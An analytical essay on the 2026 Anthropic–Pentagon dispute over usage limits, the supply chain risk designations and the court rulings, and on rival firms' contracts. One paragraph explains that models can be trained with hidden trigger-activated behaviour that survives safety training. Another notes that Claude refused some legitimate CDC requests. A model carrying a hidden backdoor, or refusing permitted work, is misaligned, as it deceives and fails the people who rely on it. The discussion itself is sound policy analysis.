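Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". His main concern was speed. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that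 a model may not do what people intend. He also set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. Read literally, that could include the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons, because a directive, not a statute, requires it.

Some of the projects in the memorandum come close to Anthropic's limits. One, Agent Network, is to build AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with AI. So the ban on autonomous warfare could plausibly have interfered with something the Pentagon wanted to do.

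Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by email from early December to early March. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Amodei's illness in December delayed the talks and that Michael wrote on 14 January to restart them. The next day Amodei explained the proposed limits at length, writing that they reflected how the models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. Michael asked him to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses. The emails were polite, the two men traded draft contract language, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

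### Why Amodei kept the two limits

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies should use AI for their defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. His position differs sharply from that of the Google employees who opposed Maven. He began his February statement by calling the use of AI to defend democracies a matter of "existential importance", and he says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

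Mass domestic surveillance falls under the exception. Amodei accepts that some of it is legal and considers this the problem. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and until recently it took a person to combine many of them into a picture of someone's life. If that takes an analyst a day, 1,000 analysts can cover about 250,000 people in a working year, or fewer than one American in 1,000. A capable AI model could cover everyone. The law was written when the cost of labour protected most people's privacy, and it has not changed as that protection disappears.

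Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is more practical. He calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and thinks fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. But he says today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, but by his account the Pentagon did not accept.

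It is hard to prove that a weapon is reliable enough. If a model attacks the right target in 300 trials out of 300, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. In a war with 10,000 such attacks, an error rate of 1% would mean 100 attacks on the wrong target. Human crews also hit the wrong targets, so the fair comparison is between the model's error rate and theirs. Amodei's statement gives no error rates for models or human crews.

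The Pentagon's own directive requires realistic testing before anyone fields an autonomous weapon, so it can fairly ask why a supplier should judge reliability. Anthropic knows better than anyone how its models fail, which is a good reason to listen to its warning but not necessarily to let it decide. Anthropic's case for a contractual ban became stronger when Hegseth's memorandum listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles.

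As models improve, the reliability argument for limiting their use in weapons will weaken, but the argument for limiting their use in surveillance will become stronger, because a better model can extract more information about people from the same data. Anthropic could therefore reasonably drop its limit on weapons one day and keep the one on surveillance.

### A question about the Maduro operation

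On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Claude through Palantir's software in the operation. Pentagon officials were angry because they believed that someone at Anthropic had questioned this use of Claude.

Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive had commented to a supplier of operational software about Claude's use in an operation. The order names neither the executive nor the operation, although the description matches press accounts of the Maduro raid. In an internal memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that "during a time of active military operations" Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use that their own terms clearly permitted. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object, and he said publicly that it had never objected to any particular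 operation.

The record does not show what the executive asked. The question may have been whether Claude had worked properly, or whether the raid was legal or right. Michael did not point to anything Anthropic did to stop the use of Claude. A supplier that cannot see what its customer does has to ask in order to find out whether the customer is keeping to the contract. But the question understandably alarmed officers. If they thought Anthropic might be deciding whether to withdraw, they could not be sure of having Claude for the next operation.

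The raid also shows a weakness in the phrase "all lawful uses". The administration called it a lawful arrest, while many international lawyers thought it broke the United Nations Charter's ban on using force against other states. American courts rarely review military operations, so in practice the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful.

### The ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act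 to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He repeated the offer of an orderly handover and said the Pentagon was entitled to choose a supplier whose views were closer to its own. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that its product was essential. They are less contradictory than they sound, because an untrustworthy supplier is most dangerous when the customer cannot do without it. But forcing a suspected saboteur to supply more software would make little sense.

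At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted that federal agencies must immediately stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Agencies such as the Pentagon would have up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

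The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael's memo of 2 March gives several reasons for the designation: Anthropic's terms went beyond the law, it wanted an "approval role" in operations, it used the talks for publicity, and it questioned the use of Claude during an operation. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that day.

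That day, an internal message also leaked in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies". In Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, he apologised for the message's tone and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost for as long as the handover took. He pointed out that the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post, covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

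By then the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies had also begun cutting Anthropic off, and more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries about working with it. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. It sued on 9 March, and Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March.

If the Pentagon had only wanted different terms, it could have ended the contract. Instead, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every agency and every defence contractor, including for work unrelated to defence. That punishment is hard to justify even if the Pentagon was right about the contract.

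### The Pentagon's case against a private veto

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a weapon or stop paying for a war, but voters cannot remove Amodei. If every supplier writes its own rules for the armed forces, the country's military policy will depend on which products it has bought. Hegseth made this point when he wrote that the president and the people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces.

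A supplier with different views could set limits that people who admire Anthropic's two might oppose. An executive who thought America should stay out of a war over Taiwan could forbid the use of a model to defend the island and call it a matter of conscience. Ukraine had already had to accept the views of Starlink's owner on where its forces could use the service.

Commanders also need tools that work. Terms such as "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" are vague, and an officer defending a base against drones has no time to consult a supplier about them. Michael said in a sworn statement that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If this is accurate, Anthropic made a bad proposal, because it would have given an executive a say in the middle of a battle. With a fixed ban, a commander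 would know to bring another tool. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations, and Amodei says that it never wanted one.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the argument more carefully than Hegseth did. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that once the military has built a company's product into its systems, the company should not keep a "private veto" over what the law allows. He thinks the uncertainty creates a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

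The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Anthropic could argue that banning these uses would not prevent anything the Pentagon wanted to do, and the Pentagon could reply that accepting one supplier's list would invite every other supplier to write its own. Neither wanted to give way on who sets the rules, even if they agreed on most of the rules themselves.

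### Declining to sell

Almost everyone in this dispute, including Thayer, accepts that a firm may refuse to sell to the military. Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was the exception. A democracy may decide that some needs are urgent enough to override a company's wishes, but it is much less clear that this law lets a president order a company to change its product or remove safety terms from a contract. If the government had several willing suppliers, as Hegseth said, it also lacked the usual excuse for compelling an unwilling one.

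### Selling with limits

Anthropic's power to block a military operation by limiting its product depended on whether the military could use another product instead. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", and said this would have been a mistake even without the dispute. His admission supports the view that Anthropic's terms mattered a great deal in early 2026. It also suggests that the Pentagon could fix the problem by buying from several companies, without any change to those terms.

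Anthropic's terms included the two bans from the start, and the Pentagon used Claude under them for about two years before asking Anthropic to remove them. The Pentagon could read the limits in advance, which Ukraine could not do with Starlink. Thayer's complaint about embedding would be fair if Anthropic had waited until the military depended on Claude to add the limits.

The accountability argument is stronger against the limit on weapons than against the limit on surveillance. Voters elect a president and Congress to decide how to fight an enemy, and a private company has technical knowledge of that subject but no special authority over it. But the fact that officials were elected is a poor reason to trust them with surveillance of voters, because they could use it to stay in power by intimidating opponents, journalists and protesters, which would weaken the elections that give them their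 authority.

A company's contract is still a weak way to protect citizens, because a competitor can sign one without the same limit. Only Congress can protect them whichever company signs, for example by requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying Americans' data. The White House memorandum of June forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which does not cover the legal purchases Amodei objects to. Europe's AI Act would not help either, because it excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Constantin also reports that Michael thinks the free market and talks with industry can deal with any harm from AI. If so, he should have objected less to Anthropic's terms, since suppliers in a free market can set conditions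 on what they sell.

Until Congress acts, a supplier may reasonably offer a product with limits on its use, and the Pentagon may reasonably refuse to buy it. If the two sides agree on limits, the military should apply them itself during operations, and a court or an arbitrator should settle any dispute afterwards.

### Keeping control after delivery

A supplier that can change or switch off a weapon while soldiers are using it has a much more dangerous power than one that only sets contract terms. The Pentagon is right to refuse to depend on any supplier with that power. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation.

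The evidence does not support this claim. Once Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access that copy or see what users type. The copy does not change, and updating Claude means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands.

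Lawfare reports that the government also feared "undisclosed guardrails", meaning that Anthropic could build its moral views into a model before delivery without telling the Pentagon. This is technically possible. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training can fail to remove the hidden behaviour. Ordinary tests might also miss it. But any developer could do this, and the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had. A company planning secret sabotage would also have had more reason to accept the Pentagon's terms than to argue about them for three months.

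A model that openly refuses requests is a more ordinary problem. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, presumably because questions about dangerous germs look alike whoever asks them. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An unexpected refusal during an operation could badly harm an army, so a supplier should tell it beforehand what a model will refuse to do.

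A static copy of a model protects the Pentagon only while that copy is good enough, because a developer that cannot switch off the copy can still decline to deliver the next version. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of release, so his forces need their suppliers' cooperation again every few months.

### Critics who think Anthropic was already too close

Opponents of military AI say the argument over two limits distracts from everything Anthropic had agreed to do. It had dropped most of its restrictions, allowed offensive cyber operations and helped plan military operations. Claude could help choose a target as long as a person made the final decision.

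*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In the July 2025 contracts, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and war at Cambridge, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The contracts make it hard to see Anthropic as a reluctant outsider, though many of the pages are heavily redacted and they show more about what the companies agreed to build than about how the military later used it.

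Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) objects to the deference in Amodei's March statement. Days after the government had tried to ruin his company, he wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than differences. He had an obvious reason to write that if he hoped to save a contract and calm customers, but it also fits what he has always said about arming democracies, so he probably meant it.

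The surveillance limit also protects only Americans, whereas Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei supports lawful foreign spying. Protecting only Americans makes sense if mass surveillance is wrong because it gives a government too much power over its own voters. But if it is wrong because it violates the privacy of innocent people, the same objection applies to foreigners, who cannot vote against the government spying on them.

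Anthropic's position is consistent, though someone who rejects all military work will disagree. A company can believe that its country needs a strong army and still think that a few uses of its technology are wrong or unsafe. Critics make a better argument when they point out that Anthropic gave up one restriction after another while trying to keep a valuable customer, and that the public learned the details mainly from lawsuits.

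### Removing Claude from military systems

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. Claude was inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, where it helped sort and analyse intelligence, so the military kept using it while replacements arrived, including during combat. Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude, and the removal went ahead.

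Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". The Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether by 5 October, according to a BBC report cited in iNews24's Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). That was about a month later than planned, because Claude was built into so many systems.

Michael says that Maven's users much prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find xAI's Grok far faster than either. He has a strong interest in saying so, and no independent comparison is public. Another official told Vincent that work which takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Claude, but attributed the difference mostly to GenAI.mil's lack of AI agents and other features. Claude was clearly replaceable within about seven months, but it is unknown whether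 the change harmed the military's work in the meantime.

Anthropic's refusal therefore did not stop the Pentagon from using frontier models without the company's two limits, but it made those limits a national issue and showed other suppliers the possible consequences of refusing. In June the White House followed with its memorandum on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* interprets the memorandum as an attempt to prevent similar disputes.

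The rest of the government has been less consistent. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos that month. Many civilian agencies still use Claude in some form.

Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon systems. Lin struck down one designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even if Anthropic won completely in court,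 the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

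## The court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026 under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Lin struck down one designation on 27 August. In Washington, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other on 25 September. The Pentagon justified both largely with the same four-page memo by Emil Michael. The courts reached different results partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The judges also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and whether it should have warned the company first.

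### Two laws with one label

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared attacks on the Pentagon's computer systems through a global supply chain. It passed 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in 2018, a year after the government ordered civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments | The head of any executive agency |
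| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Products covered | Technology for national security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Warning to the company | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless national security is urgent |
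| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must report to Congress.

The Pentagon can stop buying from a company without these laws, by ending a contract or letting it run out. A designation also removes the company's product from systems that contractors build or run for the Pentagon.

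Anthropic's brief in Washington (Anthropic, 2026) separates the two designations because they depend on different statutes. After losing in California, the government made the same distinction, telling the D.C. Circuit that the designations were "distinct agency actions" (quoted in MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

### Lin's finding of retaliation

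The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish a company for what it says. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had met all three conditions. Some of the best evidence came from Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Hegseth and Trump had also attacked Anthropic's ideology when they announced their measures, a day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

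The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without going public. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had praised Anthropic and cleared it for top secret work while the same two limits applied. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The government's lawyers also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by signing.

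That concession hurt the government, but Hegseth's ultimatum supports its account. On 24 February, he threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic did not accept the term. Amodei publicly refused two days later. The refusal therefore clearly mattered, but it is less certain that it would have led to the designation without the publicity. The government had to prove that it would have, so the doubt counted against the government.

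Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that the government did not have that freedom here, because an ordinary customer cannot order every federal agency and every defence contractor to shun a company. She added that the government would lose even if it did. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether it could lawfully cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

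### Notice, contractors and the thin record

The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to a hearing before the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for contracts. In a real emergency, the government may act before a hearing. Lin relied partly on a decision that the D.C. Circuit itself had made nine days earlier. The appeals court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

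Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. An earlier exchange could well have helped, because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that it was able to interfere with Claude during an operation.

Hegseth's announcement also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". As written, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government conceded that no statute authorised this and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin read the order literally because Hegseth had never withdrawn it and the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that disobeyed.

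The paperwork for the formal designation was also weak. Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters mentioned none. In court, Michael warned on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates.

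Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet § 3252's definition. She read the law as covering covert acts and hacking, not an open disagreement over a contract. A vendor, she wrote, "does not become a potential adversary" by asking questions or insisting on its terms. Even with great deference to the Pentagon, she could not accept its position because it had given no concrete reason to expect sabotage.

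Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and some of its claims against agencies that had taken only temporary steps or no action. She granted an injunction against the unlawful measures but left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

In April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

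At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that an AI model's unpredictability could itself justify treating the model as a risk. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin later reasoned that if every supplier's model is a black box, that is not a reason to exclude only Anthropic's.

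Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a news site about AI, quotes the main passages. The majority's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Under § 4713, a supply chain risk exists if "any person" might "manipulate" how a product is built or runs and thereby "deny" the government its use.
2. A person can manipulate a product without any bad motive.
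3. Anthropic uses training to shape what each new version of Claude will do.
4. The Pentagon needs new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
5. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably treat its continued use of Claude as a supply chain risk.

The court said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Under this approach, Anthropic's point that it had no hidden switch was not enough, because the company would still decide how the next copy behaved even if it could not interfere with the one the Pentagon already had.

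The fourth step is sound, given how quickly Hegseth wanted new models. The second is much more doubtful. In its favour, Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, and it wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary". But "manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and judges often read a general word in that position as similar in meaning to the words before it.

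Henderson read it that way in dissent. She thought "manipulate" required intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and that Anthropic's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" did not qualify. (The Clearinghouse appears to be mistaken in summarizing her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition.) She also warned that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon make the same threat to whichever company replaced Anthropic.

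Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements point to different threats. Henderson's reading seems better. Every software company shapes what its next version will do, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" covers almost all of them. The law's other conditions could still restrain an agency, but the majority applied at least one of them leniently. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each use of Claude for a milder solution.

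### The disagreement over speech and notice

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, because that law's definition is narrower. Anthropic could therefore be a supply chain risk under one statute but not the other. The difference in definitions does not explain why the courts also disagreed about the Constitution.

The D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety, but it found that the Pentagon had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The judges had already called that refusal the "impetus" for the designation in their April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy.

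The courts may have disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit considered only Claude's removal from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a contract dispute could plausibly explain. Lin also considered the ban on every other agency and the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which a dispute over the Pentagon's terms explains much less well. Anthropic's refusal was probably the main reason the Pentagon stopped using Claude, while anger at the company's public statements probably explains why the government went so much further. But the memo behind both designations includes Michael's complaints about the press, so the D.C. Circuit's conclusion that speech played no causal part is hard to accept.

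Bot Mutiny reports that the majority considered any mistake over notice harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. In the majority's view, a company that has "already mounted a failed challenge" cannot complain that it did not get to make the challenge earlier. The court also held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards.

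This is the least convincing part of the ruling. Hegseth had ended his February announcement with "This decision is final", and an official who has said so in public is less likely to change course than one who has not yet decided. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's decision to give its staff 180 days to remove Claude and to keep using it in a war. If the Pentagon could safely use Claude for six more months, it could probably have given Anthropic a few days to respond.

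### What outsiders told the courts

Outsiders can advise a court through friend-of-the-court briefs. Most of those filed in Washington supported Anthropic and came from groups that rarely agree. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and CDT, two leading civil liberties groups, offered a brief in favour of preliminary relief. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends rights online, joined the libertarian Cato Institute in another brief. The law firm BCLP (2026) wrote one for the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a free-market group, arguing that the government had violated the First Amendment.

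Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also sided with Anthropic. Their support makes it harder to describe the case as the military against Silicon Valley, though it does not prove Hegseth wrong about what the forces need.

Companies that sell to the government made the most practical complaint. Lin's ruling quotes trade associations that described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and contractors who did not know what to do about products already containing work by Claude. Their members feared that the government could treat them the same way without findings or a hearing. Technology associations also sided with Anthropic in Washington (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). In California, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage the people who know the technology best from discussing its dangers.

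The government's only outside supporter in Washington was the America First Policy Institute, Thayer's think tank, which argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker one for calling the company a security threat, because the Pentagon could keep all its authority over war by buying a different model.

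### What a firm risks by refusing one term

Suppose a company sells software that analyses satellite images, and its licence forbids using it to track Americans in the United States. The Pentagon asks the company to remove that condition, and the company refuses.

| What the government might do next | Lin's reasoning | The D.C. Circuit's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| End the contract and buy elsewhere | Lawful | Not in dispute |
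| Exclude the software from Pentagon systems, including those that contractors run | Unlawful under § 3252 without some reason to suspect covert sabotage | Probably lawful under § 4713, if the company shapes how future versions work |
| Hear the company only afterwards | Unlawful unless there is real urgency | Lawful if the Pentagon needs to move quickly |
| Forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company | Unlawful | No ruling |
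| Punish the company for criticising the government | Unlawful | Unlawful, but harder to prove if the company has also refused a term |

The ruling under § 4713 matters more than the one under § 3252. A future defence secretary can choose § 4713 and avoid § 3252's narrower definition. Every challenge under § 4713 goes to the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling is now precedent, whereas a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Any other agency head can also use § 4713, so a health or transport department could try to exclude a supplier that refused its terms.

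The reasoning fits some suppliers better than others. A company that sells steel plate cannot influence it after delivery, so disagreeing with how the Navy uses a ship built from it would not make the company a manipulator. Software and AI companies are much more exposed to this reasoning because their customers depend on new versions.

A designation also makes refusing more expensive. The satellite software company might earn $100 million a year from the Pentagon and $1 billion from businesses that hold Pentagon contracts. If refusing loses it only the Pentagon's business, it loses $100 million. If there is also a 50% chance of a designation that would lead those businesses to cut their purchases by 30%, the expected loss is $100 million + 0.5 × $300 million = $250 million. Some companies would give up $100 million for a principle but not $250 million. Anthropic told Lin that if all the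 measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients.

Some of this loss can happen even without Hegseth's unlawful order to contractors. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports advice from lawyers at Blank Rome that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not require that, but a contractor may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that it never uses Claude for Pentagon work.

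The law therefore still lets a firm refuse a contract term, but after September it gives a software firm little protection from a designation that punishes the refusal. Congress could change this by limiting § 4713 to deceptive or hostile acts, and the Pentagon would still be free to choose its suppliers.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions.

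Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials urged the court to side with Anthropic. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, they argued that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI, and Catholic theologians separately argued that it follows church teaching.

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict over notice give the other judges good reasons to rehear this one. A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude until the full court ruled.

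The California case may not be over either. The government appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, appeals in the two disputes could take years.

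## The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI

While Anthropic was fighting its exclusion, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI accepted the term it had refused, letting the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI and Google say they share Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If their contracts do rule out those uses, Anthropic could have had its two limits without a dispute with the Pentagon.

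### The 2025 prototype agreements

In July 2025 all four companies signed prototype agreements with the Pentagon, each worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the contract records that Biddle describes, besides supplying software, the companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, train its staff and take part in war games. In return they could receive test data and briefings on military operations, threats and plans, which would help them design products to meet the military's needs. Google also agreed to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI.

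The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that this is a conflict of interest and that the public would do better to rely on independent assessments. Developers know things about their unreleased models that no outsider can know, so the Pentagon has good reason to ask them, but it would be unwise to ask only them.

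These agreements paid for prototypes, and the companies needed further deals to put their models on classified networks. xAI had one by late February 2026, OpenAI signed one on 27 February and Google followed in late April. Nolan reported in Fortune that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms by early May.

### OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons

OpenAI published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the day after signing it. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. These conditions hardly limit this use, since the Pentagon decides what its operations require.

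The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This condition applies less often than it might seem, because no federal statute requires human control of conventional weapons, and a person's decision to launch a weapon that then operates by itself can satisfy the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

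If the Pentagon's senior reviewers approved a drone that picks its own targets after launch, the drone would comply with policy, so OpenAI's limit probably would not apply to it. Anthropic's ban would have kept Claude out of that drone whatever the reviewers decided. OpenAI's third "red line", against automated high-stakes decisions, has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that existing rules already reserve for a person.

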